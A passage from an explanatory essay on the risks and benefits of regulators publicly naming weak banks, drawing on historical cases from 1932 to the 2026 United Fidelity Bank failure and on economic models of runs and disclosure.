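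Depositors who stay calm in the first quarter after an announcement may still run later. Bank of New England's depositors ran in January 1991, after the bank announced another large loss. They withdrew roughly $1 billion within days, and the authorities closed the bank. Because the run came more than a year after the public learned of the bank's agreement, it does not suggest that disclosing the agreement alone would have destroyed the bank.

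In most cases, the company also announced the news well before the regulator did, so it could choose the timing and wording. Securities rules required disclosure only if the company's lawyers considered the order material, which gave companies a lot of discretion to stay silent. Bank of New England's managers said they had not thought their agreement material and revealed it only when reporters asked. Investors may react differently to a regulator's list that includes no explanation from the bank.

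Finally, the study covers fairly large companies whose shares still traded. Jordan and colleagues sensibly excluded four companies whose shares had fallen below $2, because a trivial change in such a low price is a large percentage change, but this removed some of the companies closest to failure. Most small banks have no traded shares, so they weren't in the sample. Outsiders know least about these banks, so a public order might come as more of a shock, but their customers are more likely to have deposits within the insurance limit.

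The study is good evidence that naming a troubled bank does not usually start an immediate run. It does not show what would happen at the weakest banks, or test whether managers reduced their risks because investors had reacted.

### India's public restrictions on weak banks

In India, the public routinely learns which banks are under special restrictions, either from the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises the country's banks, or from the banks themselves. Under the Reserve Bank's Prompt Corrective Action system, a bank that crosses published thresholds for low capital or high bad loans can face limits on dividends, new branches and lending. Because the thresholds use financial ratios, outsiders can often see a bank approaching them, so naming the bank reveals less than publishing an American bank's rating would.

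By 2018, 11 of India's 21 state-owned banks were under these restrictions. None of them failed. By September 2022, nine were free of the restrictions and the other two had been merged into other banks. But some people misunderstood what the restrictions meant, and in 2017 rumors spread on social media that some of the banks would close. The Reserve Bank had to explain that they were still operating normally for customers.

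Depositors had a strong reason to stay calm, since the government owned these banks and was putting new capital into them. Lakshmi Vilas Bank, a private bank, fared worse after coming under the restrictions in September 2019. In November 2020, the authorities temporarily limited withdrawals and merged it into the Indian arm of the Singaporean bank DBS. The Reserve Bank cited continuous deposit withdrawals as one of Lakshmi Vilas's problems. The bank also had mounting losses and a failed merger, so the withdrawals may have had little to do with the restrictions. Still, the contrast suggests that the public will tolerate a list of weak banks more easily if it believes the government will pay for any failures.

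### United Fidelity Bank

A recent American failure shows that depositors may do little after a public warning. The OCC publicly criticized United Fidelity Bank of Evansville, Indiana, three years before closing it on November 27, 2026. The bank had $5.9 billion in assets. NPR's *Federal regulators close Indiana's United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure* (2026) put the expected cost to the insurance fund at $1.83 billion, almost a third of those assets.

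#### What the public could know

United Fidelity had grown quickly by lending to builders and owners of affordable apartments. On October 31, 2023, it agreed to a consent order, a type of formal enforcement action. The OCC (2023) published the order on November 16 and cited unsafe or unsound practices in the bank's governance, lending, and management of liquidity and interest rate risk. Anyone could then find it in the agency's online database.

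The Federal Reserve's *Written Agreement* with the bank's parent companies followed on June 18, 2024, and required them to support the bank and to seek permission before paying dividends. The Federal Reserve (2024) announced the agreement a week after it was signed, so both actions were public well over two years before the bank failed.

The consent order described United Fidelity Bank as in "troubled condition," according to Current's *Pedcor-owned United Fidelity Bank taking steps to address unsafe or unsound practices* (2024). That phrase did not reveal the bank's rating, because a consent order is normally enough to put a bank in that category.

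#### What depositors did

The city of Carmel, Indiana, kept much of its money at United Fidelity. Mayor Sue Finkam, who took office in January 2024, told Current that her team discovered the order during the transition. Financial advisers assured the city that its money was fully insured, but it still invited banks to compete for its business. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *United Fidelity’s failure spotlights Pedcor’s financial ties to Carmel* (2026) describes United Fidelity as Carmel's primary bank for eight years. The relationship began in 2016, so the city seems to have moved its main account in about 2024.

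Other public money remained at United Fidelity. The bank held an average of $127 million in the first half of 2024, the sixth-largest balance among 18 banks, according to a list in The NewsLINK Group (2024) that appears to cover Indiana's state accounts.

Deposits did not collapse later either. Visbanking's *United Fidelity Bank Fsb* (2026) reports $5.42 billion of deposits at the end of 2025, down less than 2 percent in a year. Brokered deposits, which a bank obtains through middlemen, fell by 27 percent to $1.58 billion, which implies that all other deposits grew by about 14 percent. US rules restrict brokered deposits at banks that are under an order to maintain particular levels of capital, as United Fidelity was, so the fall may reflect those rules rather than market discipline. The comparison begins at the end of 2024, so it does not rule out withdrawals during the first year after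 the order.

Most depositors had little reason to fear losses, because only about $217 million of the bank's deposits, or 4 percent, was uninsured at the end of 2025, compared with almost half of deposits across the industry.

The bank's accounts also looked fairly healthy. According to BankRegReports' *United Fidelity Bank, FSB*, only 0.53 percent of its loans were nonperforming at the end of 2025, and its capital was well above the legal minimum. The one obvious weakness was that the bank was paying 4.76 percent for its funds while earning 3.16 percent on its assets.

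The bad loans appeared in the accounts very late. Freedom Bunker's *FDIC Shutters $6BN Indiana Lender In Biggest Bank Failure In Two Years* (2026) reports that nonperforming loans rose from $16.7 million in June 2026 to $2.16 billion in September, about 70 percent of the bank's lending. That month, the OCC capped the bank's deposits and declared it critically undercapitalized, but it still had $5.4 billion of deposits at the end of September.

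It is less clear what happened over the next eight weeks. The OCC closed the bank because it was "likely to be unable to pay its obligations" or meet depositors' demands. Business Today's *Biggest collapse since 2024* (2026) reports that First Citizens, which took over the bank, assumed about $4.5 billion of deposits, excluding certain brokered ones. That is roughly $900 million less than the September figure, and the difference could be those brokered deposits, withdrawals in October and November, or both.

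#### Whether the bank changed course

After the order, United Fidelity slowed its growth and its lending for affordable housing, hired senior officers and, over the year to February 2024, added about $100 million of capital, a spokeswoman told Current. But the OCC had demanded better management and minimum levels of capital, so the order could explain these changes without any pressure from depositors. The changes also could not undo loans the bank had already made, and at the end of 2025 it still had $3.15 billion in loans on apartment buildings.

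The consent order was a more useful warning than the bank's published figures for bad loans. When the OCC issued it, the bank had earned about $200 million in two years, and the lending weaknesses the order identified did not produce large reported losses until 2026. Supervisors may now find it harder to issue a similar order so early. The November 2026 rule that narrowed "matters requiring attention" also narrowed the definition of "unsafe or unsound" practices, as National Law Review explains. The conduct must now have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so, or put the insurance fund at material risk. United Fidelity's lending might have met that test in 2023, but examiners would have had to make the case while the bank was reporting large profits.

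## How publishing names can cause a bank run

Depositors reacted mildly to the orders that American regulators disclosed after 1989, and hardly at all to the one against United Fidelity. Opponents of naming troubled banks worry more about a rarer event, a run that causes a bank to fail when it would otherwise have survived. Economists have modeled how this could happen, and much of the best evidence comes from the Great Depression, before the United States had federal deposit insurance.

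### How withdrawals can break a solvent bank

Most research on bank runs starts from a model that the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. In the model, a bank repays depositors in the order in which they ask, so each depositor's best choice depends on what the others do. Keeping money in the bank is better if the other depositors do the same, because the bank will be able to pay everyone with interest. But if the others are withdrawing, it is better to withdraw before them, because the bank may run out of money before it has repaid everyone. Either expectation can come true because enough depositors hold it, so a run can happen even when all of them are rational.

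A hypothetical bank has $20 million in cash and $85 million in loans. It owes depositors $100 million, so its capital is $5 million. Its borrowers will repay in full if the bank can wait, but anyone who buys the loans at short notice will pay only 70 percent of their value. Insurance covers $60 million of the deposits, and the other $40 million is uninsured.

The bank can pay the first $20 million of withdrawals from cash without losing anything. After that, it has to sell $1.43 of loans for every $1 it pays out, which costs it 43 cents of capital. In millions of dollars:

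capital left = 5 − 0.43 × (withdrawals − 20)

| Withdrawals | Loans the bank must sell | Loss on the sale | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 32 | 17.1 | 5.1 | −0.1 |
| 35 | 21.4 | 6.4 | −1.4 |
| 40 | 28.6 | 8.6 | −3.6 |

If a regulator names the bank and customers withdraw $25 million, the bank survives with a little over half its capital left. If they withdraw more than about $32 million, it becomes insolvent and the regulator's warning comes true, even though the loans were equally good in both cases.

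Suppose withdrawals reach $35 million. The customers who withdrew have all their money, but the bank still owes the others $65 million, and its remaining loans are worth at most $63.6 million. If the authorities had to sell those loans at 70 percent of their value as well, they would raise only about 68 cents for each dollar of deposits. A customer who expects the others to withdraw is therefore better off withdrawing too.

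The amount of withdrawals the bank can survive depends on its capital and the price it can get for its loans. With $2 million of capital instead of $5 million, it would become insolvent once withdrawals passed about $25 million. If it had the full $5 million and could sell its loans for 85 percent of their value, it could lose all $40 million of its uninsured deposits and stay solvent. Borrowing against the loans can work better still because the bank does not have to sell them, which is the main reason governments run emergency lenders for banks.

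Most banks on a problem list have thin capital or doubtful loans, so they would tend to have low breaking points. This fits Correia and colleagues' conclusion that runs have rarely brought down strong banks.

A bank that fears withdrawals can protect itself by lending less and keeping more cash, but this passes some of the harm on to its borrowers. In *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, Mitchener and Richardson estimate that panics forced American banks to cut their lending by $6.1 billion between July 1929 and December 1932, or 17 percent of all loans outstanding just before the Depression.

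### Why a published list differs from private knowledge

Diamond and Dybvig's model explains why a run is possible, but not when one will happen. Later models connect runs to the bank's condition. *Information Management in Times of Crisis* (Anderson and Copeland, 2020) describes one by the economist Thomas Eisenbach, in which depositors run when the news about their bank is bad enough. That threshold depends on the wider economy, and banks are much more vulnerable in bad times. A list that did little harm in a calm year might therefore cause runs during a crisis.

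When depositors all receive news about a bank at once, each also learns what the others have just learned. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analyzed this effect in the early 2000s. Suppose an uninsured depositor earns 1 percent more by staying than by moving the money, and would lose 10 percent if the bank failed. Staying is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 11.

This depositor would have little reason to leave after learning privately that examiners had rated the bank 4. Banks rated 4 are only about 2 percentage points more likely to fail within a year than banks rated 1, and the other depositors would have heard nothing new. If the regulator publishes the rating, every depositor has to guess how the others will respond. Fear of a run could then push the chance of failure above 1 in 11, even though the rating alone would not have persuaded anyone to leave.

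### The lists of 1932

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) was a government lender that Congress created in January 1932 to help struggling banks. Only the 39 percent of American banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System could borrow from its discount window, an emergency lending facility. The RFC lent to both members and nonmembers, taking their assets as collateral. It kept its borrowers' names secret and sent the banks messages in code. By June 1933, 44 percent of all American banks had received RFC loans, according to *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017).

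The secrecy ended after the RFC lent $90 million to a Chicago bank chaired by Charles Dawes, who had resigned as head of the RFC in June 1932, shortly before the loan. According to a Cato Institute history of the RFC, accusations of favoritism led Congress to require monthly reports naming new borrowers. President Hoover signed the law on July 21, after the Senate majority leader assured him that the public would not see the names without Congress's approval.

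On August 22, South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, released the first list, and newspapers including the *New York Times* printed it. Anbil and Vossmeyer write that Trimble acted on his own initiative, but Butkiewicz, an economist who has written a history of the RFC, writes that the Speaker of the House ordered the publication.

The first list covered only loans that the RFC had approved between July 21 and July 31. Later lists, the last of them in January 1933, extended this period to the end of December and added loans from the RFC's first months, before July 21, but only those of more than $100,000.

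For researchers, this was close to an experiment. A bank whose loan the RFC approved on July 20 stayed off the first list, while a bank approved a day later was on it, regardless of either bank's condition. The comparison is imperfect because the July 21 law also relaxed the RFC's collateral requirements, which may have attracted weaker borrowers.

#### Deposits at the named banks

Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more money from banks on the lists than from banks left off them. An earlier version of the paper (2017) also reports that the stigma faded for the first banks named once later lists named more banks. Depositors may have realized that borrowing from the RFC was common and therefore not a sign of unusual weakness. The most nervous customers may also have already left.

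The size of the withdrawals is harder to measure. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, cites a 2015 draft in which Anbil found that being named lowered banks' ratio of deposits to assets by 5 to 7 percent. This can understate the withdrawals, because a bank's assets usually shrink too when it pays out deposits. For example, a bank with $100 of assets might have had $70 of deposits, a typical ratio at the time. If it replaced lost deposits with RFC loans, keeping its assets the same, a 6 percent fall in the ratio would mean that it had lost about $4 of deposits. If it paid depositors from its cash or by selling assets, the same fall would mean that it had lost about $12, or roughly 18 percent of its deposits.

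Most named banks could probably have survived even the larger loss. In the five states Vossmeyer studied, these banks held cash worth 19 percent of their deposits on average, so a typical bank would not have needed to sell many loans in a hurry. Vossmeyer estimates that publication raised a named bank's probability of failure by only about half a percentage point.

#### Banks that stopped asking for help

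Vossmeyer also examined whether banks became afraid to borrow, using the RFC's index cards for every bank in Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee. Of these 1,794 banks, 908 applied for help. The RFC approved 800 of them, and the early newspaper lists named 192 of those approved. The table shows how many requests the RFC received each day.

| Period | All requests, including renewals | First-time applicants |
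|---|---|---|
| Before the first list | 4.71 | 3.45 |
| After the first list, before deposit insurance | 4.03 | 0.60 |
| After deposit insurance | 4.65 | 1.23 |

Total requests fell only slightly because banks that had already borrowed kept applying, but new applicants almost disappeared. The RFC was rejecting applications at about the same rate as before, so banks had no new reason to expect a refusal.

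Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. A new lender tends to receive a rush of first-time applicants when it opens, and by August 22 the RFC had already received 696 first-time applications from these five states. But the timing suggests that publication contributed to the fall. In the statistical model that best fits the daily figures, applications hardly changed after the law of July 21 and dropped sharply after newspapers printed the first list a month later.

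To estimate the harm, Vossmeyer identified 218 banks that never applied to the RFC but closely resembled those it had helped. Of these, 37 failed. If all 218 had borrowed, their average probability of failure would have been 1.6 percentage points lower, equivalent to three or four fewer failures. The estimate is rough because Vossmeyer chose the banks by comparing their accounts and does not know why each one did not apply.

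The effect on lending was clearer. Every $10,000 the RFC lent to a bank led to about $5,740 of additional loans on the bank's books in 1935. The figure was $319 lower if newspapers had named the bank. Banks that did not borrow from the RFC would have made about $6,640 of additional loans for every $10,000 borrowed. In these five states, publication seems to have done more damage by discouraging banks from borrowing than by frightening depositors at the banks that borrowed.

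#### Banks that switched lenders

Members of the Federal Reserve could also borrow from its discount window, which kept borrowers' names secret and charged about 1.5 to 2 percentage points less than the RFC, but was less flexible about collateral. Anbil and Vossmeyer used the records of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, whose district covers much of the Southeast, to see where banks borrowed after the first list appeared. Of those that had borrowed from the RFC, 67 switched to the discount window or stopped borrowing altogether.

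A later paper, *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2019), compares 44 national banks that borrowed from the RFC after the leak with 88 that used only the discount window. Neither group includes the named banks. At the end of 1931 the two groups looked alike, each with capital of about 13 percent of assets. Two years later, the ratio of US Treasury securities to deposits was 12 percentage points lower at the RFC borrowers than at the discount window borrowers. Treasury securities are easy to sell, so the RFC borrowers were less prepared for withdrawals.

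Anbil and Vossmeyer conclude that weaker banks stayed with the RFC while stronger ones left to protect their reputations. A bank's choice of lender therefore revealed a weakness that examiners could not have seen in its earlier accounts. Publicity made borrowing from the RFC a more accurate sign of trouble, but it also drove away sound banks that could have used the money.

The named banks did worst. Their loans fell by 15.3 percentage points relative to those of banks that used only the discount window, according to an earlier draft by Anbil and Vossmeyer. That is a much larger drop than Vossmeyer's $319 in $10,000, but Vossmeyer compared named banks with other RFC borrowers. The discount window banks were probably stronger to begin with, so part of the gap likely reflects the named banks' own weakness.

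### Whether publication undid the RFC's work

Atlee Pomerene, who chaired the RFC at the time, called publication "the most damnable and vicious thing that was ever done." Economists disagree about whether the damage was that great. Butkiewicz (1995) found that RFC loans cut bank suspensions almost in half before the first list appeared, but made little difference afterward. But Mason (2001), in *Do Lender of Last Resort Policies Matter?*, studied individual banks and found that those whose loans became public were more likely to survive. Mason's dissertation, *The determinants and effects of Reconstruction Finance Corporation assistance to banks*, had also found no evidence that publicity reduced banks' chances of survival.

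Butkiewicz looked at how the RFC's total lending affected bank failures across the country, so the results would also reflect banks that publication had scared away from borrowing. Mason looked at which banks survived. Publication could have made the RFC less useful to the banking system by discouraging many banks from borrowing, while doing little harm to those that still borrowed.

That does not explain why banks with publicized loans did better. The Cato Institute suggests that the most vulnerable banks stopped applying once they could no longer borrow in secret, which would have left the RFC with healthier borrowers. This is hard to reconcile with Anbil and Vossmeyer's finding that the weaker banks stayed with the RFC. Their finding applies to Federal Reserve members, and Mason's banks were members too.

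The change in the RFC's terms is a more convincing explanation. In its first months, the RFC demanded a bank's best assets as collateral, and it had first claim on them if the bank failed. Mason argues that this may have caused some failures, because it left less for depositors and gave well-informed depositors a reason to withdraw their money. The RFC relaxed its requirements from July 1932, weeks before the first list appeared. Most borrowers whose loans became public had therefore borrowed on better terms, which may have helped them survive despite the publicity.

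Butkiewicz's later paper, *The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the gold standard, and the banking panic*, also found that the direct damage was limited. It tested whether more banks suspended operations in states where the lists had named a larger share of banks, after allowing for falling farm incomes and earlier suspensions. Publication increased failures, but by a small number compared with the number of banks named, and it did not set off the national panic of early 1933.

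Butkiewicz also cites Keehn and Smiley, who matched the lists against banks that had closed and concluded that publication may have contributed to 264 suspensions. That figure is better read as an upper limit, since some of those banks would have closed anyway.

### Borrowers are not the same as problem banks

The 1932 lists named banks that had borrowed, not banks that a supervisor had judged likely to fail. The RFC was supposed to lend only to solvent banks, and nobody published the names of those it turned down. A listed bank had therefore, in principle, been judged solvent, and it had just received cash. About half the banks in Vossmeyer's five states applied for help, whereas examiners have given ratings of 4 or 5 to only about 3 percent of banks in recent decades. Depositors would have better reason to worry about a bank on a problem list than about one on the 1932 lists.

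The 1932 lists were more dangerous in other ways. A depositor who saw a bank's name on them also learned that the RFC might have first claim on the bank's best assets. Publication discouraged banks from seeking help, because a bank could stay off the lists by not borrowing, whereas it cannot avoid an examination in the same way.

The reopening of the banks in March 1933 was closer to a published rating. President Roosevelt had closed every bank in the country to stop the panic, and regulators then decided which ones could reopen and when. About 11,000 opened within three weeks and another 3,000 over the next three months. Roosevelt told the public that a bank that opened later was just as sound as one that opened on the first day.

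Depositors treated a bank's reopening date as a sign of its health. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that banks that reopened quickly attracted more deposits than those that reopened only a few weeks later, and that the difference lasted through the 1930s. The dates were partly informative, since regulators tended to open banks with more capital and reserves first. But regulators were short of time and under political pressure, so some weak banks also opened early and attracted more deposits.

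Banks that reopened late lost business, but the panic did not return. Money flowed back into the banking system, and counties whose banks had reopened late recovered no more slowly than others. One likely reason is that Roosevelt had promised that only sound banks would reopen, so customers could take even a late reopening as a sign that their bank was sound. Customers of a bank on a problem list have no such reassurance.

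### New York stops publishing bank accounts

If information can cause runs, withholding it should prevent some of them. New York's state banking regulator tried this in 1933. It decided that depositors were still "panic-stricken" after the nationwide bank closure, and it excused the banks it supervised, until 1935, from printing their balance sheets in local newspapers. National banks in New York had a different supervisor, the OCC, and had to keep publishing theirs.

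Anderson and Copeland compared the two groups. They left out New York City and other financial centers, so most of the banks in the study were small and took deposits from local households and lent to farms and small manufacturers. The regulator was not collecting balance sheets, so Anderson and Copeland used figures from a directory that Rand McNally sold to bankers. Few ordinary depositors would have seen it.

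Until 1933, deposits had moved in much the same way in both groups. That year both lost deposits, but the state banks lost fewer and ended up with about 4 percent more than if they had followed the same path as the national banks. Anderson and Copeland checked two other explanations. One was that all national banks could borrow from the Federal Reserve, but the result also held when they looked only at state banks that were Federal Reserve members. The other was a federal reform, which would be expected to cause a similar difference in neighboring New Jersey, but they found no significant difference between state and national banks there.

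The study is good evidence that withholding information can keep deposits in banks during a panic, but the 4 percent estimate may overstate the effect on the whole banking system. If a worried customer moved $100 from a national bank to a state bank, the gap between the two groups would widen by $200 even though no money had left the system.

New York also introduced its policy just after the government had promised that only solvent banks would reopen, which gave depositors some assurance about banks whose accounts they couldn't see. The regulator hid the accounts of every bank it supervised, rather than the names of a few it considered likely to fail.

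The gap disappeared in 1934, the year federal deposit insurance began. Anderson and Copeland infer that households no longer needed to watch their banks, so it no longer mattered whether a bank published its accounts.

### What deposit insurance changes and what it leaves exposed

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, insurance works because a depositor who is certain to be repaid gains nothing by being first in line. In the earlier example, customers with $60 million of insured deposits could ignore a problem list, so the bank would become insolvent only if about four-fifths of the uninsured money were withdrawn. If insurance covered $70 million, the bank could survive the loss of all the uninsured money. If there were no insurance, as in 1932, the withdrawal of any third of the deposits could make the bank insolvent.

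Deposit insurance therefore limits how much we can learn from the 1930s about naming banks today. The effects in 1932 were fairly modest even though depositors had no federal insurance and the country was in a depression. A bank today whose deposits are nearly all insured, as United Fidelity's were, should face less risk from being listed than a bank did then.

Even so, insurance may not stop a loss of trust from spreading. In India, a 2013 undercover investigation revealed money laundering at several major banks, and the regulator responded with unusually heavy public penalties. Becker Friedman Institute's *Banking on Trust* (2024) summarizes research showing that deposits also fell at nearby branches of banks that had done nothing wrong, by between 0.35 and 1.58 percent for every halving of the distance to an offending bank's branch. Withdrawals were larger in regions where people trusted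 institutions less. Indian deposit insurance then covered only 100,000 rupees per depositor. The effect is small, but it suggests that people elsewhere may not always tell banks apart as American investors did after 1989.

The danger is greater at banks with many large depositors. At Silicon Valley Bank, 94 percent of deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the bank's failure.

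Uninsured depositors can also leave much faster than they used to. In the September 2008 run on Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, customers withdrew about $17 billion in ten days, roughly 9 percent of its deposits. On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost money selling bonds and needed new capital. The Federal Reserve's review reports that customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and that managers expected to lose another $100 billion on March 10. The authorities closed the bank that morning.

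Silicon Valley Bank had real losses, so publicity did not destroy a healthy bank. Its failure still showed how quickly a public announcement can set off a run when most of a bank's customers have uninsured deposits and many of them know one another. At that speed, the bank in the example would have used up its cash within the first day and then needed an emergency loan within hours to avoid selling its loans at a loss.

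Most of the reassuring evidence on naming banks predates online banking. Customers of the RFC's borrowers in 1932 and of the banks that received public orders after 1989 mostly had to visit a branch, write a check or make a phone call to move their money. Supervisors often had days or weeks to arrange a loan or find a buyer.

After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the government repaid all their depositors in full, including those above the insurance limit. Customers of a listed bank might stay because they expect the same treatment, but the law does not guarantee it, and someone who can move money in minutes has little reason to risk a loss. A published list would therefore be most dangerous for a weak bank that relies on large uninsured deposits.

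## What economic models say about how much to disclose

A regulator can name every weak bank, name none, or choose a policy in between, for instance naming only the worst ones or publishing names only during a crisis. Economists who have modeled this choice disagree about which policy is best, mainly because they make different assumptions about what banks know about themselves, whether banks can still reduce their risks, and who pays if depositors run.

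### How information can destroy insurance

Publishing accurate information can do harm even if nobody panics. For example, ten banks might each have $5 million of capital and know that one of them is about to lose $10 million, but not which one. If they agree to share the loss, each pays $1 million and all ten survive. But if a supervisor names the bank before they agree, the other nine have no reason to share the loss, and the named bank fails.

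The announcement leaves the whole loss with one bank that cannot bear it, although the total loss stays the same. Before the announcement, each bank had a one in ten chance of being that bank, so all ten would have preferred the supervisor to stay silent. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. Real banks share risks when they lend to one another, buy derivatives or sell assets whose exact value nobody knows yet.

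Staying silent works only if the ten banks together can cover the losses. If six of them were each about to lose $10 million, an equal share would be $6 million per bank, more than any of them has. Sharing the losses would cause all ten to fail. The supervisor could then save four banks by naming the other six.

### Naming only some of the weak banks

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013, revised 2018) examines this trade-off in a model where a bank can sell an asset to investors. Investors know what share of banks are weak but not which ones, so they pay the average value of the banks they cannot tell apart. A bank gets an extra benefit if it raises at least 1 unit of cash, perhaps because it can then finance a profitable project or avoid a run. The regulator knows each bank's condition and commits in advance to a rule for what to publish.

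In a simplified version with 100 banks, 60 are strong and worth 1.2 each, and 40 are weak and worth 0.6 each. A bank survives only if investors value it at 1 or more.

| What the supervisor does | Average value of unnamed banks | Banks that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Names no banks | 0.96 | 0 |
| Names 10 of the 40 weak banks | 1.00 | 90 |
| Names all 40 weak banks | 1.20 | 60 |

If the supervisor stays silent, investors value every bank at 0.96 and even the strong ones fail. If it names all the weak banks, the strong ones survive alone. The best policy is to name only ten, because the other 90 are then worth exactly 1 on average:

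(60 × 1.2 + 30 × 0.6) ÷ 90 = 1

Each strong bank is worth 0.2 more than it needs to be, so together they have a surplus of 12. Each weak bank is 0.4 short, so that surplus can cover 30 of them. Investors break even, since they pay 1 for banks worth 1 on average. The owners of the strong banks bear the cost, because they receive 1 for a bank worth 1.2.

A small change in the mix of banks reverses the conclusion. If 70 of the 100 banks were strong, the average would be 1.02 and disclosing nothing would save them all. Naming all the weak banks would then cause 30 failures for no benefit. American banks today are closer to this case, since only about 1 percent of them were on the problem list at the end of September 2026.

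The best policy in the table also requires the supervisor to name ten weak banks and protect 30 identical ones, which would be hard to defend to the ten. If the supervisor had to treat identical banks alike, it would have to name all 40 or none, and full disclosure would be the better choice.

Real weak banks need different amounts from the group. A bank worth 0.9 needs only 0.1, while a bank worth 0.6 needs 0.4. To save as many banks as possible, a supervisor would therefore name the very weakest, as a short problem list does. Goldstein and Leitner show that in some versions of the model the regulator should instead protect the weakest banks and name banks in the middle, because the weakest are the least likely to recover by luck and so may gain the most from protection. This result disappears once a bank can deliberately make itself weaker and the regulator cannot choose at random between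 similar banks.

#### When banks know their own condition

So far, the strong banks have accepted a price of 1 because they do not know that they are strong. Suppose instead that each bank knows its own value and gains an extra 0.1 from being funded. A strong bank will then refuse any price below 1.1. To raise the average value to 1.1, the supervisor can protect only 12 of the 40 weak banks, so 72 banks survive instead of 90. Disclosing nothing also stops working when 70 of the banks are strong, because the average value is only 1.02. The strong banks drop out, leaving only weak banks for sale.

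Goldstein and Leitner conclude that regulators generally need to disclose more when banks know their own condition. Regulators may also need to sort banks into more than two groups, because a very strong bank will not join the same group as one that is barely sound. Under the more realistic version of Goldstein and Leitner's rules, the regulator leaves out the worst banks, puts the middle ones in one group and puts the strongest in one or more separate groups, which looks more like a short scale of public grades than a list of names.

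It is unclear which assumption fits real banks better. Examiners get much of their information from the bank itself, which suggests that its managers know at least as much as the examiners do. But Simons and Cross found that insiders at companies whose banks were about to be downgraded were more often buying shares than selling them.

The model also leaves out some of the main arguments for publication. Each bank's quality is fixed, so disclosure cannot push managers to improve it. The 90 survivors are only the banks that get funding, and the model counts every weak bank among them as a success, even though a weak bank that stays open may lose more of its depositors' money.

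### Why secrecy has to bind the banks too

In the example, a strong bank that could prove its condition would be worth 1.2 to investors instead of 1. Its owners would gain by publishing the supervisor's rating and have no reason to consider the effect on weak banks. But once all 60 strong banks had published their ratings, investors would know that the other 40 were weak. Only 60 banks would survive, as if the supervisor had named every weak bank.

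Economists use the term unraveling for the process in which disclosure by the strongest firms leads weaker ones to disclose too. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain it using CAMELS ratings. Banks with the best rating publish it so that investors will not confuse them with the rest. The next-best banks then publish theirs, because investors would otherwise group them with weaker banks. This continues down the scale until only the weakest banks have not published, and investors can infer their rating from that.

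Prescott and Slivinski conclude that voluntary disclosure has the same effect as publication by the supervisor. A supervisor that wants to keep ratings secret therefore has to stop banks from revealing them, which is why US law does not let a bank advertise even a top rating. Insurers who asked banks for their ratings before 2005 could have set off this kind of disclosure, because a bank that refused might have seemed to be hiding a bad rating.

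Unraveling requires that strong banks can prove their strength in a way weak banks cannot fake. If investors know that one of two banks is weak, both will claim to be the strong one. As Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) point out in *Runs versus Lemons*, a government has no stake in which bank is weak, so investors have more reason to believe the government. An official rating is therefore valuable to a bank that is allowed to disclose it.

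A ban on publishing ratings cannot prevent every kind of unraveling, because banks can reveal their strength by what they do. In 1932, stronger banks stopped borrowing from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation after newspapers began to name its borrowers, which made the banks that kept borrowing look weaker.

### Disclosure in crises and in normal times

The pooling example suggests that a supervisor should disclose little when most banks are sound and more when many are not. Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta reach a similar conclusion from a model of runs in *Transparency in the Financial System*. According to *Stress tests: when is full disclosure too much information*, from the Smith School of Business, their model covers solvent banks that depend on short-term debt. These banks need lenders to keep renewing their loans, and lenders may refuse if they expect other lenders to refuse.

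Bouvard and colleagues find that the regulator should disclose more about individual banks in a crisis than in normal times. In normal times, lenders think well enough of the average bank to renew their loans to all of them, so information about individual banks can only frighten lenders away from the weaker ones. In a crisis, lenders may be so worried about the average bank that they abandon every bank. Disclosure can then save the stronger ones.

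If the regulator publishes names only in bad times, people will learn that publication means times are bad. A regulator that sees a crisis coming will then be tempted to stay silent and let lenders assume that all is well.

The earlier numbers can illustrate the problem, although Bouvard and colleagues use a different model. Suppose that 70 of the 100 banks are strong in a good year and 60 in a bad year, and that investors cannot tell which it is. If they trust the supervisor to name banks in bad years, they take silence as a sign of a good year and value each bank at 1.02. The supervisor could then exploit their trust by staying silent in a bad year. But if investors expect silence in both kinds of year and think good and bad years are equally likely, they value each bank at 0.99. Every bank then fails even in a good year, unless the supervisor finds another way to reassure investors.

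Bouvard and colleagues conclude that this temptation can lead to too much secrecy and make a systemic crisis more likely. An earlier version, *Transparency in the financial system* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2012), considers a regulator that has to commit to a level of transparency in advance. That removes the temptation, but the regulator must then trade off how often crises happen against how severe they are. A law requiring a problem list every quarter would be such a commitment. It would stop supervisors from hiding bad news in a crisis, but it would also name weak banks in calm years when silence might have protected them.

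Secrecy helped banks in New York to keep deposits during the panic of 1933. This could still fit the model, in which silence works in normal times, because depositors may have trusted the average bank enough after the government promised that only sound banks would reopen.

### A laboratory test

*Should regulators always be transparent?* (Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people behave as these models predict. In the experiment, 304 students at a German university played depositors. In each of 36 rounds, the computer paired students at random. Each student in a pair had 400 units in the same bank and had to decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to withdraw early or wait.

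If either student withdrew early, the bank collapsed and was worth only 400. A student who withdrew alone got the full 400 and the other got nothing. If both withdrew, they got 200 each. If both waited, each received the bank's long-term return. When that return was below 200, the students did better if both withdrew. When it was between 200 and 400, they did better if both waited, but each could gain by withdrawing alone. When it was 400 or more, waiting was a good choice for a student who expected the other to wait.

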